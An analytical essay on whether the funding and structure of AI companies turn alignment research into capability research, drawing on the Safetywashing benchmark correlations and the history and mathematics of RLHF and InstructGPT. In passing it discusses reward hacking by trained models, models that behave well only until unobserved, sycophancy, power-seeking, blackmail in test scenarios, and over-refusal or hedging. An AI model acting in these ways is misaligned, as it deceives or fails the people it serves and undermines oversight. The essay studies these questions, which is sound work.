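# Whether the structure and funding of AI organisations turn safety research into capability research

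## The claim and what would count as evidence for it

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue what the people who build or use them intend. Some alignment researchers work at companies that also sell AI systems. In 2022, people who described their work as alignment helped build chat assistants at three of these companies: OpenAI, DeepMind (which belongs to Google's parent company) and Anthropic (which former OpenAI staff founded). OpenAI developed ChatGPT partly from its work on InstructGPT, a version of its GPT-3 language model that came from "techniques developed through our alignment research", according to OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022). *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022) describes DeepMind's assistant, Sparrow. Anthropic's first paper presented a language assistant as a "laboratory for alignment",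 according to Ngo's *What just happened?* (2026), a critical history of the field by a former DeepMind and OpenAI researcher. People who worried about the dangers of advanced AI had helped build the products that drew billions of dollars into advancing it. One explanation is that the companies' structure and need for money turned safety research into capability research.

### Alignment, capability and the side effect

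Alignment research is work meant to make AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend, including systems too capable for people to check directly. Capability research is work that lets AI systems do more, or do the same things more cheaply or reliably, whatever the motive. Because the first definition depends on a project's aim and the second on its effect, one project can easily meet both.

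InstructGPT was both alignment research and a product improvement. OpenAI trained it with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the first model is trained to produce outputs that the second scores highly. The resulting model did more of what users asked, which is alignment in the plainest sense. Kahn (2022), in *OpenAI says its making progress on “The Alignment Problem”*, reported the release for *Fortune* as progress on alignment. By OpenAI's account, this was also the first time the company had applied its alignment research to its product. InstructGPT became the default model on OpenAI's service for outside developers.

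A capability side effect is an unintended gain in AI capability, investment or commercial value from safety work. If a team wanted the commercial gain all along, it is not a side effect, though the two cases look much the same from the outside.

In Ngo's summary, the alignment community planned to advance alignment faster than capability, so capability gains from safety research were tolerable if the safety gain outweighed them. But nobody has units for comparing the two. In the discussion under the essay, one commenter argued that even one unit of capability for each unit of safety would improve on the present ratio. Another replied that no one can tell how much research makes up a unit of either, especially before doing it. A more usable version compares levels instead of amounts: when AI systems reach a given capability, how well can people align them, and would they have done better if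 researchers had chosen other projects?

### Five kinds of organisation

If organisational form matters, it should matter through who pays, who decides, and what the organisation has to deliver to keep going. The table gives typical cases.

| Kind | Who pays | Who decides | What it must deliver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier laboratory: a company that trains the most capable general AI models | Investors, customers, sometimes a parent company | Executives and a board, with researchers choosing projects inside the teams and budgets they get | Competitive models, at a pace that rivals help to set |
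| Start-up | Early investors, later customers | Founders, with investors holding some say | Something that wins the next round of money |
| Nonprofit | Foundations and private donors | A director and a board | Results that persuade funders to renew |
| University group | Public research funders, foundations, sometimes companies | The academic who runs the group | Papers and trained students |
| Government institute | Taxpayers, through a ministry | Officials under ministers | Tests and advice that a government can use |

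Real organisations can fit more than one of these rows. *Common misconceptions about OpenAI* (Hilton, 2022) described a company that sold access to its models but ultimately answered to a nonprofit's board. Jacob Hilton, then a researcher there, counted roughly 100 people in capability research, 30 in alignment and 15 in policy. Leaders controlled staffing and resources but largely let researchers choose their research directions. OpenAI released models to earn revenue, fund further research and learn about safety.

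If that account was right about delegation, commercial pressure at OpenAI would have worked more through headcount than through orders, because a chief executive who never tells an alignment team what to study still decides how large it gets. The account needs some care, though, because OpenAI's chief executive and chief technology officer both reviewed a draft, and in March 2026 Hilton added that many of the account's claims no longer held and that OpenAI's leaders tend to make misleading statements.

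Organisations without products also face funding pressure. Sequent, an alignment organisation that Import AI (2026) covered in June 2026, wants 40 to 80 full-time staff within a couple of years and $100–150 million to start with. It doubts that the laboratories' empirical programmes can give confidence, before anyone trains a superintelligent system, that things will go well. If it can show that it has successfully explored many parallel lines of research, it would try to raise at least ten times its initial sum. Sequent's further funding therefore depends on research progress, whereas a frontier laboratory's funding depends in large part on having a model that customers want. The claim about organisational form is about this difference.

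### The claim as a chain

The claim has three steps. An organisation needs something, such as revenue, a launch or new investment. That need changes which projects it chooses, staffs or continues. The change then produces more capability and less safety than pursuing the organisation's stated aim would have. Any of these steps can fail. For example, a company may badly need money but leave its alignment team alone, or it may redirect the team towards customers' problems and get better safety research as a result.

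Few people dispute the commercial need. Evidence that it changes choices is harder to find, because it has to come from someone who saw the choices being made. Sam Marks leads Anthropic's work on scalable oversight (methods for judging AI work that people cannot reliably judge unaided), and in a reply to Ngo reported publishing less than before. Much of the unpublished work is routine, and some of it would reveal how Anthropic trains its models. But some of it also makes models more commercially valuable, and publishing that would mean a fight with colleagues who care more about winning the commercial race or who worry about speeding up competitors. On this account, commercial need changes who benefits from a piece of safety research, but not which research the team does. Marks also finds Anthropic's leaders generally reasonable when safety staff ask for things. That counts somewhat against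 the claim, although, as Marks acknowledges, leaders who were good at seeming reasonable would leave the same impression.

Launch decisions offer a cleaner comparison. OpenAI and DeepMind both trained language models on human feedback and published the results in 2022. OpenAI released its models straight to paying developers, while DeepMind did not release its model, Sparrow. Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher at DeepMind, called Sparrow a research proof of concept that was not ready to deploy, according to VentureBeat's *Why DeepMind isn’t deploying its new AI chatbot*. The technique alone therefore did not determine commercial use. The difference may have been temporary, since Ngo judges that Sparrow was important for the later development of Gemini, Google's family of commercial models.

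The phrase “less safety than the stated aim would have” also implies a comparison. One commenter on Ngo's essay pointed out that critics switch between two baselines, one in which these researchers did nothing and one in which they did only safety work. A group could easily have left alignment better off than the first baseline but much worse off than the second. The claim needs the second baseline, or something near it, though even that doesn't suit every organisation. OpenAI's charter, which Hilton quotes, says the company will “attempt to directly build safe and beneficial AGI” (artificial general intelligence), so hiring capability researchers is consistent with its stated aim. The claim applies to projects that went ahead in the name of alignment, and to organisations whose founders promised something narrower.

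### Four rival explanations

Perhaps the organisation doesn't matter, because the techniques improve both safety and capability wherever anyone develops them. Marks thinks it “basically inevitable that alignment progress will accelerate commercialization”, since many of the most visible faults in AI products are alignment faults. Evidence for this view would be the same technique having the same side effect when a university or a government institute develops it. If laboratories instead pick the techniques with the most commercial overlap, while bodies without products pick others, then the organisation does matter to some extent. Laboratories do seem to have a choice, since a member of the team behind *Safetywashing*, a study of how far scores on safety tests simply track general capability, wrote under Ngo's essay that only about half the safety benchmarks the team examined were highly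 correlated with it.

Laboratories may also attract a certain kind of person. Ngo admits joining OpenAI in large part for money, prestige and closeness to power. If selection explains the pattern, ambitious researchers would do capability-heavy work at a nonprofit too. If the claim is right, their work should change when their employer does, so researchers who move can help distinguish the two explanations. Paul Christiano, who led early work on RLHF at OpenAI, and Hilton, who worked on its web-browsing model WebGPT, both left for a small organisation devoted to alignment theory. A commenter raised this as a difficulty for explanations based on researchers' desire for influence. Their moves fit the claim better than they fit selection, but the support is weak because people choose when to leave, and a researcher whose interests have already turned to theory will naturally go where others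 do theory. Irving moved from OpenAI to DeepMind and did similar work at both, favouring larger language models and then training them on human feedback. That fits either account, because both employers were frontier laboratories.

If a particular person or group had not done the work, others might have done it anyway. Christiano and Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, debated this counterfactual in the comments on Christiano's *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. Christiano doubted that RLHF depended on any one group. He argued that John Schulman, a reinforcement learning specialist whose team built ChatGPT, would have arrived at RLHF or something equally good. Habryka replied that Schulman also cared about safety, and might have chosen not to work on RLHF if someone had argued forcefully that it was removing an obstacle to commercial use. Habryka would find it more convincing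 if there were RLHF teams at organisations that did not descend from Christiano's involvement.

The three assistants of 2022 do poorly on this test because Anthropic's founders and Irving all came from OpenAI. A better candidate is FLAN, a Google model that OpenAI cited as related work when it announced InstructGPT. Its developers trained it to follow instructions using existing academic datasets, without human comparisons of outputs. So another group was working towards a similar result by a different method, which gives the rival explanation some support but doesn't show that anyone else was about to adopt RLHF.

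Even if we knew that a competitor would have done the same work a year later for the revenue, that would only give the individual alignment researcher an excuse. Companies would still put the same pressure on research, so the claim about organisational form could still hold for the industry as a whole.

The researchers may also have foreseen the side effect, judged that the benefits outweighed it, and been right. Marks still thinks that implementing RLHF was the correct first step before studying more ambitious methods of oversight. When told that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field and a critic of the laboratories, had praised one of OpenAI's early human-feedback papers, Ngo also conceded that the work might have been “a reasonable bet at the time”. According to a further correction in the thread, Yudkowsky was praising the researchers for measuring how far they could push the method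 before it broke down, which is not the same as endorsing RLHF.

A dated record would separate a bet from a rationalisation. If researchers wrote down their reasons in advance, along with the result that would count against them, and changed course when that result arrived, this would be evidence of a bet. If their reasons shifted to suit each new product, this would support the claim. Christiano has supplied part of such a record, though only afterwards. In the discussion of *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he wrote that he had expected some follow-up methods to start working on fairly small models, and was wrong by about two orders of magnitude. He concedes that researchers could have waited for others to develop RLHF and meanwhile worked on approaches better suited to small models. He seems to be checking a forecast against what happened, but his comments do not show whether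 the employer's needs had made the forecast easier to believe.

These explanations can be true together. A technique can overlap with capability everywhere and still get more staff at organisations that can sell it. A research bet can also be defensible even if a company was very glad to fund it.

### The state of the evidence

No experiment has varied organisational form, for example by randomly assigning similar researchers to a company or a university and comparing what they produced five years later. The available evidence comes from people who change employers, techniques that appear in several settings, and organisations whose funding or ownership changes. In every one of these cases, something else changes at the same time. The cases are also few and not independent. So many of the same people have moved between OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic that the three companies may amount to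 one or two independent observations rather than three.

Most of the remaining evidence is recollection, often from people defending or regretting their own past, and it can be wrong on important points. Dario Amodei led OpenAI's research on scaling laws (how performance improves with size and data) before co-founding Anthropic. Ngo originally criticised him for being unwilling to hold back even the scaling laws paper, but retracted the criticism after commenters produced evidence that OpenAI had delayed the paper for about six months and reported that Amodei had opposed publishing it.

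The record is also skewed, because a project that someone declines for safety reasons produces no paper. Jan Kulveit, of a research group in Prague, recalled in a comment on the same essay that in early 2023 the group discussed several ways to get more out of language models, such as giving them space to write out their thinking, and deliberately published none of them. A history based on publications and products will miss most of this restraint, whether inside or outside laboratories.

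The people closest to the events also disagree about how large the effects were. In his exchange with Habryka, Christiano guessed that powerful AI would arrive one to four weeks later if ChatGPT had not been released. Habryka's estimate was eight to sixteen weeks.

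## How much safety and capability overlap in the techniques themselves

To see whether the overlap lies in the technology itself, researchers have checked whether models that do better on general tests also do better on safety tests. This is indirect evidence, because nobody can rerun the history of RLHF with a university in OpenAI's place. Ren, Basart and colleagues, most of them from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, made the largest early attempt in *Safetywashing* (2024). The title refers to presenting capability gains as safety progress, whether or not anyone intends to mislead.

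### From test scores to a correlation

The team started with 12 capability benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) on subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They collected scores for 26 chat models and, in a separate analysis, 27 base models, which lack the later training that turns a model into an assistant. They put the scores in a grid with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, then rescaled every column to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 so that benchmarks with widely spread scores would not count for more than the others.

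Next they used principal component analysis to reduce the 12 columns to one capability score per model. Each model's score was its value on the first principal component, which is the weighted sum of the columns that varies most across the models (with the squares of the weights adding up to 1). Among the chat models, this component captured about 71% of the variation in all 12 columns. Scores ran from −7.56 for a very small Qwen model to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B, and only the differences between scores are meaningful.

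Finally, the team took each safety benchmark, reversed its scale where necessary so that higher meant safer, and calculated the Spearman correlation between safety and capability, which compares how the models rank on the two measures. With *n* models and no ties, the correlation equals 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)), where *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks.

Suppose five models rank in the same order on capability and safety, except that the top two swap places. The squared differences in rank add up to 2, so the rank correlation is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. A company could raise its score on this safety benchmark just by training a more capable model, so a higher score would be poor evidence that its safety team had achieved anything.

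If the safety ranks are instead 4, 1, 5, 2, 3, the squared differences add up to 22 and the correlation is 1 − 132/120 = −0.1, so capability barely predicts safety. The benchmark may be measuring a separate safety property, or it may just be a bad test. Ren and colleagues warn that a low correlation doesn't prove a benchmark is good. Five models is also a very small sample. Of the 120 possible orders, five give a correlation of 0.9 or more, so chance alone would produce one about 4% of the time.

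As an example of a high correlation, the team cited the mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams, whose scores correlate at about 0.82. The team's capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.68 on average. They treated any correlation below 0.40 as low.

### What tracked capability in 2024

The main analysis covered about twenty safety measures for language models, roughly half of them closely tied to general capability, and an appendix added more measures. The table shows some of the results for chat models. A positive number means more capable models scored as safer.

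| Area | What the benchmark checks | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Human-preference alignment | Quality of replies in conversation, with a language model as judge (MT-Bench) | 0.79 |
| Human-preference alignment | Users' votes between two anonymous models (Chatbot Arena) | 0.62 |
| Scalable oversight | Questions about long passages (QuALITY) | 0.89 |
| Scalable oversight | Graduate-level science questions (GPQA) | 0.78 |
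| Truthfulness | Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA, multiple choice) | 0.81 |
| Moral knowledge | Recognising everyday moral judgements (ETHICS) | 0.82 |
| Bias | Group differences in decisions such as loans (Discrim-Eval) | 0.33 |
| Resistance to jailbreaks | Refusing harmful requests despite three kinds of trick prompt | −0.28 to −0.43 |
| Moral conduct | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text adventure games (MACHIAVELLI) | about −0.5 |
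| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer the user prefers | −0.67 |
| Hazardous knowledge | Not knowing facts useful for weapons or cyberattacks (WMDP) | −0.81 to −0.88 |

The strong correlations include human-preference alignment, the area closest to RLHF. Some of the best base models beat many chat models on MT-Bench, although nobody had trained them to be assistants. Raw ability evidently matters a lot when people or judges compare replies.

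The measured overlap between an area of safety research and capability can depend heavily on the scoring method. When models wrote their own answers to TruthfulQA, truthfulness alone correlated with capability at only 0.33. A model can do well on that score by declining to comment. When the score also required answers to be informative, the correlation rose to 0.73. Much of the overlap seems to come from requiring answers to be useful as well as true.

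Calibration, or how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, is a more exact example of this. One common measure, the Brier score, adds the squared gap between confidence and accuracy to a second term that shrinks as the model gets more answers right. Suppose one model is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time, while another is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, so the first term is zero for each. The second term is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for the first model and 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for the second. Lower scores are better, so the more knowledgeable model scores better even though the two are equally well calibrated. Across chat models, the Brier score correlated with accuracy at 0.96, while a measure using only the first term correlated at 0.20.

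Several of the authors helped to build benchmarks that the paper tests. Some of these, including WMDP and MACHIAVELLI, came out as distinct from capability, which might raise suspicion of bias, but ETHICS came out as largely a capability test.

### Newer models and newer tests

Those results describe open models from 2023 and 2024. GPT-4o, which the team scored separately, was clearly ahead of them all. The closest update is *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, September 2026), which ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and kept 48 for analysis. It compared benchmarks directly with one another instead of computing a general capability score, so it is not a strict replication. Tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability tests than with other tests of the same safety concept. For privacy and unsafe behaviour, the correlation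 with capability was strongly negative. The paper's overall findings held both for models released before October 2024 and for those released after.

They also tested, for each pair of benchmarks, whether two hidden abilities per model predicted its individual answers better than one. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the second ability improved predictions by 0.012 for an ethics test paired with a capability test, and by the same amount for two capability tests. By this measure, an ethics test differs from a capability test no more than two capability tests differ from each other.

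Some of the apparent overlap may come from how models are graded rather than from the technology. Benchmarks that used a language model to grade free-form answers tended to rank models similarly, and in one version of the analysis, sharing this grading method predicted similar rankings far better than sharing a subject did. A university that graded its models differently might therefore report a different overlap for the same technique.

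More capable models tend to do better on some safety tests of AI agents, which act through software tools, and worse on others. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested up to 22 models in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, which they describe as exploratory. In one benchmark, models judge whether records of an agent's actions are unsafe. When the researchers gave equal credit for recognising safe and unsafe records, scores correlated at 0.71 with a test of general knowledge. When they counted only how often a model correctly cleared the safe records, the correlation was 0.16. More knowledgeable models were somewhat worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, with a correlation of −0.44. These figures could easily change. Two of the safety tests correlated at −0.64 across seven models, which suggested a trade-off, but at +0.02 across 18.

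It is hard to speak of a single overlap between safety and capability, because safety benchmarks don't all measure the same thing. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, collected answers from 192 models on eight safety benchmarks and found that no single factor could account for them. One factor explained 47% of the variation, while three explained 77%. How strictly a model refused harmful requests had almost no relation to how truthful it was. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reused Ren and colleagues' data to analyse nine safety benchmarks whose scores don't track capability, and found little correlation among many of them, apart from the three on jailbreaks.

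Desai et al. and Fonseca Rivera et al. both found that models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones. Refusing more therefore makes a model safer but harder to sell, whereas making it more truthful improves the product.

### What the correlations leave out

These studies compared finished models and did not measure the effects of any research project. Newer models usually get both more computing power and more safety training, so safety and capability scores could rise together even if the safety work contributed nothing to capability.

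The measure in *Safetywashing* can also understate how much a technique advances capabilities, because benchmark scores don't account for investment. A technique that makes a model pleasant enough to sell could draw billions of dollars into the field and still look harmless by this measure, because it wouldn't help the model answer any more medical questions.

A better test would take one model, apply the safety technique and measure both safety and capability before and after. Ren and colleagues considered holding the model constant, but they doubted that researchers would keep to it. In earlier work on whether image models cope with corrupted pictures, researchers had proposed measures of safety that controlled for capability, but later work drifted away from them. This is a reasonable worry about how a field uses popular benchmarks, but researchers can still run the before-and-after test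 to find out what a technique does.

The distinction is especially important for scalable oversight. GPQA was designed to have questions hard enough for experiments on how people could get reliable answers from systems that know more than they do. Stronger models do better on the questions, but an oversight experiment tests whether a person judges the answers better with a given method than without it. The correlation of 0.78 isn't evidence about that. It does support a narrower complaint by Ren and colleagues, that some work called scalable oversight has amounted to raising scores in mathematics and question answering.

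A safety property may also show real improvement as capability increases. A model that knows more can make fewer false statements, and one that understands instructions better can follow them better, both of which benefit users. Ren and colleagues accept this and conclude that safety researchers should move to problems that will persist as models grow. This advice is sensible if the trend continues and the benchmark captures the property that matters, but they also say that current alignment benchmarks miss the cases people worry about most. A high score for conversation is little evidence of how a far more capable system would behave when nobody could check its work.

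They also call alignment theory a counterproductive guide to research, which is a stronger claim than their data support. The correlations show that verbal arguments are a poor way to predict which benchmarks will track capability, but not whether theorists have picked the wrong problems.

### Is the distinction worth keeping?

In an August 2026 comment on *What just happened?*, Sam Marks of Anthropic argued that alignment progress is bound to help sales because so many of the visible faults in AI products are alignment faults, such as ignoring an instruction or telling users what they want to hear. Marks extended the argument to research on deeper problems that today's models don't yet have, because methods that work on those problems would very likely improve current models too, and current faults are useful stand-ins for future ones. Marks therefore considers the mere fact that alignment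 work sped up capability "far from decisive".

This is a stronger claim than anything in the benchmark studies, and nobody has measured it. It is plausible for following instructions but less clear for sycophancy, since some customers may like being flattered. Marks also qualifies the argument by saying that very capable models are valuable even when they are not that well aligned, and that developers compete mainly on intelligence, with alignment a secondary concern. If so, alignment work has helped to sell AI, but the industry would still have had valuable products without it.

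Another commenter described a more direct way for alignment work to speed up capability, by removing an obstacle to deployment, even if the work adds nothing to the model's abilities. On this view, a company can't deploy a model that it can't control well enough to avoid lawsuits and regulators, and without deployment it loses the profits and investment that pay for the next model.

Marks also thinks that trying to avoid the overlap damages research. The line between capability and alignment “isn't really a distinction that carves reality at its joints”, so anyone who studies one will keep encountering questions about the other. Researchers who avoid “capability questions” do worse science, and those who study them in secret slow everyone else down. Skipping simple methods also makes results harder to interpret. If a team got good results from debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides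 before a human judge, but had not studied RLHF first, it could not tell whether the debate had helped or whether the human judgements alone explained the results.

Ngo replied that no such ban was intended. While writing, Ngo had tried to keep the distinction between alignment and capability research, but gave up. Ngo wants research that tries to explain something surprising, such as work on grokking, in which a model suddenly generalises long after it has memorised its training data, and on double descent, in which a model's errors fall, rise and then fall again as it grows. Ngo acknowledged that the work on double descent is much more relevant to capability, but endorsed it anyway. Ngo objects to research that tests only whether a method works in the short term, because a yes-or-no result reveals very little.

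Marks and Ngo agree that the boundary is unsound but disagree about what to do next. Marks treats a capability side effect as an ordinary downside that researchers should weigh against the benefits. Ngo distrusts this weighing because people can nearly always find a chain of reasoning that favours their own project. Later in the discussion, Ngo sketched a replacement that sorts work by its distance from the goal. Some research attacks the hard parts of alignment directly, some aims to make that research possible, and some supports that second kind of work. Ngo called this classification blunt. Its advantage is that a project's capability side effects don't determine its category, but it still relies on researchers being honest about which problem they are attacking.

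Marks is right that a rule against capability questions would be unworkable. The benchmark results help to show why, since even dropping one term from a calibration score can change whether a measure counts as safety or capability. Some cases are still clear. Training a larger model is capability research, while testing whether a model behaves differently when its context suggests that nobody is watching is mostly not.

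### The choice that remains

Overlap largely explains why work on human preferences and truthfulness has side effects on capability. An academic group that made models more truthful and informative would probably have made them more useful too, and any company could have read the paper. The overlap can't explain why an organisation chooses such projects over work on problems such as sycophancy or power-seeking, where more capable models have tended to do worse.

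Some evidence shows what companies choose to report, though not what they choose to research. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ, a set of questions about social stereotypes, tracks reasoning tests more closely than it tracks other tests of bias, yet it is often the only bias result that companies publish with a new model. Ren and colleagues had earlier criticised Google DeepMind for presenting results on one part of BBQ as a safety measure, when the benchmark's creators had included that part as a control. Companies have an obvious reason to like a safety test on which each new model scores better, but they may just be using the test that everyone else uses. Neither team compared companies with other kinds of organisation. Ren and colleagues suspect that companies present capability work as safety work ("safetywashing") for public relations, and that researchers do so to please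 grantmakers, but they measured neither motive.

In the discussion of Ngo's essay, one commenter argued that companies have every reason to fix legible problems (those that are easy to see and understand). In this commenter's view, solving such problems early gains little, so safety researchers should first work on problems that no company has a reason to notice. Another commenter replied that a problem can be clear enough for a company to work on long before it is clear enough to make the world stop and wait for a solution. Early work on legible problems could then still matter, though less than it first appears, so the choice of project is important even under this weaker version of the argument.

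Commercial demand doesn't closely follow the benchmark correlations. The more capable models of 2024 tended to be worse at resisting jailbreaks, so jailbreak resistance counts as distinct from capability, but companies badly want it because harmful outputs embarrass them. Customer pressure should therefore favour some safety work that has no overlap with capability. That pressure should be weakest for work that neither improves the product nor answers a complaint, such as studying how a model might come to seek power. Organisations without products should differ most from companies in how much of this work they do.

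## Training on human feedback: from alignment method to chat product

RLHF went from a research paper to a mass-market product in about five years, and people who cared about alignment worked on it at every stage. Its history can therefore help show when commercial needs came in. Paul Christiano first wrote about the idea in 2015, two years before he joined OpenAI full-time. He thought the simplest plausible way to align an AI system was to train it towards actions that people rated highly. People, perhaps with help from other AI systems, would rate its actions by how much they expected to like the consequences. He expected simple versions to run into trouble, because consequences are hard to judge and because a capable system might behave well only until it could get away with behaving badly.

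### From simulated robots to summaries

Most of the machine learning researchers Christiano talked to before 2017 objected that human judgements cost too much to train on. They saw no point in discussing the deeper problems of a method they thought impractical, so Christiano set out to show that it was practical. He considered using feedback generated by a program, but Dario Amodei, then his manager, persuaded him that feedback from real people would be more convincing.

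The result was *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, published in 2017, when OpenAI had no product to sell. Christiano, Jan Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind had people compare short clips of simulated robots or Atari games, and the system learned the task from their choices.

Christiano then wanted to move to language models. He planned to have RLHF working on them by mid-2018 and a prototype of iterated amplification by the end of that year. In iterated amplification, a person answers hard questions by handing parts of them to AI assistants. Both forecasts were too optimistic by a factor of about 2.5. Geoffrey Irving, who joined OpenAI in mid-2017, was even more convinced that language was the right place to study alignment, and hoped to go from RLHF to debate between AI systems. Irving's team finished its first language project in 2019, after building a lot of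 infrastructure for training large models while colleagues developed GPT-2.

When Irving left for DeepMind, Christiano took over. The team taught models to write summaries that people preferred, and refined the method until it looked ready for production. Some of the team then began applying it to OpenAI's products, and this became a separate team under Ryan Lowe. Others did work closer to the original purpose, studying tasks whose results people need AI help to judge, such as summarising a whole book. Christiano left at the start of 2021 to return to theory, and Leike took over. By then OpenAI was selling access to GPT-3, so this is the first point at which commercial demand could have had much influence.

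### How the training works

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version of this method that produced InstructGPT. Training started with GPT-3, which had learned to predict the next word on web pages. Such a model may respond to a question with more questions, because web pages often contain lists of them.

About 40 contractors first wrote good answers to roughly 13,000 prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning. The contractors then ranked between four and nine of the models' answers to each prompt in a larger set. Ranking nine answers gives 36 pairwise comparisons and is much quicker than making each one separately.

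The rankings trained a reward model, a second network that reads a prompt and an answer and gives the answer a score, *r*. According to this model, the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is σ(*r*(A) − *r*(B)), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + exp(−*z*)) turns any number into a probability. The loss, which training tries to make small, is

−log σ(*r*(preferred) − *r*(rejected)),

averaged over all the pairs.

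Suppose a customer asks for a two-sentence summary of a news article. Answer A is accurate and the right length, while answer B is livelier but runs to five sentences. The reward model currently scores A at 1.2 and B at 0.4, and the gap of 0.8 gives A a 69% chance of being preferred. If the contractor chooses A, the loss is −log 0.69, or about 0.37, and training widens the gap slightly. If the contractor chooses B, the loss is −log 0.31, or about 1.17, and training narrows the gap more than twice as strongly. Adding five points to every score would not change the loss, which depends only on the gaps, so the researchers shifted the scale until the contractors' own demonstrations averaged zero.

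In the final stage, the reward model stands in for the contractors. The language model answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO makes high-scoring answers more likely. Nobody reads these answers during training, which is risky because the reward model is only an approximation of what people like. If training pushes too hard, the language model finds answers that score well for bad reasons. The researchers therefore subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the supervised model, so that training maximises

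*r* − β log(*p*/*p*₀),

where *p* is the probability that the model being trained gives this answer, *p*₀ is the probability that the supervised model would have given it, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

For example, if β is 0.1 and training has made answer A 20 times as likely as it was under the supervised model, the penalty is 0.1 × log 20, or about 0.30, which leaves A with 0.90. Suppose training has also made the model 10,000 times as likely to write answer C, which is full of reassuring phrases that happen to raise its reward score. C scores 1.5, higher than A before the penalty, but its penalty is 0.92, which leaves it with 0.58, less than A.

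RLHF also made the model worse at some standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. Ouyang and colleagues called this an "alignment tax" and worried that it would encourage developers to use more capable but unaligned models. They recovered most of the loss by mixing some of GPT-3's original training text into the reinforcement learning. This safety concern thus led to the same work that a product team would have wanted.

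### What InstructGPT achieved

Most of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers. An early InstructGPT, trained only on demonstrations, had been available to them since January 2021, a year before the announcement. The researchers collected what people typed into a test page for this model. Contractors had to write the first prompts because customers seldom gave plain instructions to the original GPT-3. Nearly half of the customer prompts asked for a piece of writing, and only 8.4% were chat.

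In the main test, contractors chose which of two answers they preferred. The table shows how often they chose answers from the largest InstructGPT, which has 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), over answers from other models of the same size.

| Compared with | Contractors preferred InstructGPT |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 85% |
| GPT-3 with worked examples in the prompt | 71% |
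| GPT-3 after supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations | 73% |
| GPT-3 after training on FLAN, a Google collection of academic tasks | 78% |
| GPT-3 after training on T0, a similar collection | 79% |

InstructGPT also made up facts about half as often as GPT-3 (21% against 41%) on tasks such as summarising, where the answer should contain only information from the prompt. It produced about a quarter fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3, but only when the prompt asked it to be respectful. It was no less biased. When asked to be toxic, it was much more toxic than GPT-3 because it was better at following instructions.

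The most famous result is that contractors preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. In *What just happened?*, Ngo uses this against Christiano's view that supervised training would have worked about as well as RLHF, and mistakenly adds in square brackets that the larger model had supervised fine-tuning. The larger model in that comparison was plain GPT-3, which had no fine-tuning. The chart at the front of Ouyang and colleagues' paper measures how often each model beats a 175-billion supervised model, but that model is only the common baseline. The small model was trained with both demonstrations and reinforcement learning, so its win can't show how much either contributed.

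The 73% in the table is better evidence on that question because it compares models of the same size, which roughly isolates what RLHF added to imitation. A model that wins nearly three out of four comparisons is clearly better, but that result is far less dramatic than a hundredfold reduction in size. The numbers are also fairly noisy. Supervised fine-tuning ranked above worked examples overall in the paper, yet InstructGPT beat both by almost the same margin.

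Beth Barnes, a former OpenAI researcher who founded the evaluation group METR, objected that the small model's result was probably overfitted, because the model had been trained to win the approval of the same contractors who then judged it. Ngo at first thought this changed little, but later conceded that it could bring the hundredfold figure "a long way down".

Ouyang and colleagues had partly tested for this. They hired a second group of contractors who had produced no training data, and this group preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as the first. They also split the original contractors into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth. The reward models predicted the choices of contractors in the training groups 72.4% of the time and those of contractors in the test group 69.6% of the time. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time.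 So the model had not just learned the quirks of 40 people. It could still have learned preferences common to paid raters, since the new group came from the same two suppliers. One reason to suspect this is that the 1.3-billion-parameter model did slightly worse on a test of truthfulness than a GPT-3 of the same size, although contractors much preferred its answers.

InstructGPT also tended to hedge. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could accurately predict the result, then listed the factors involved. The researchers suspected their own instructions were partly responsible. They had told contractors to reward humility about uncertain facts, but the contractors may have rewarded hedging in general, and the reward model may have learned to do the same.

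### The reasons OpenAI gave in 2022

Ouyang and colleagues presented this work as alignment research. They wrote that RLHF was a building block for several proposals to align superhuman systems, and that they learned what worked by using it on real products. They admitted that the approach did not directly address problems that would appear only in superhuman systems.

"Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" drew a first lesson for alignment research, that aligning existing models was a better investment than training larger ones, at least for OpenAI's customers' tasks. Training the largest InstructGPT took 60 petaflop/s-days of computing, compared with 3,640 for GPT-3. Both an alignment team defending its budget and a product manager asking for the same project could use that result.

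During training, contractors were also told to put helpfulness to the user first, even when a request was potentially harmful. In the final evaluation, the researchers told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, "since this is what we really care about". They said they had not done so in training because it would have required difficult design decisions, which they left for later. That is believable, because whether an answer does harm depends on how someone uses it. But a company mainly interested in sales would have postponed the same part of the problem.

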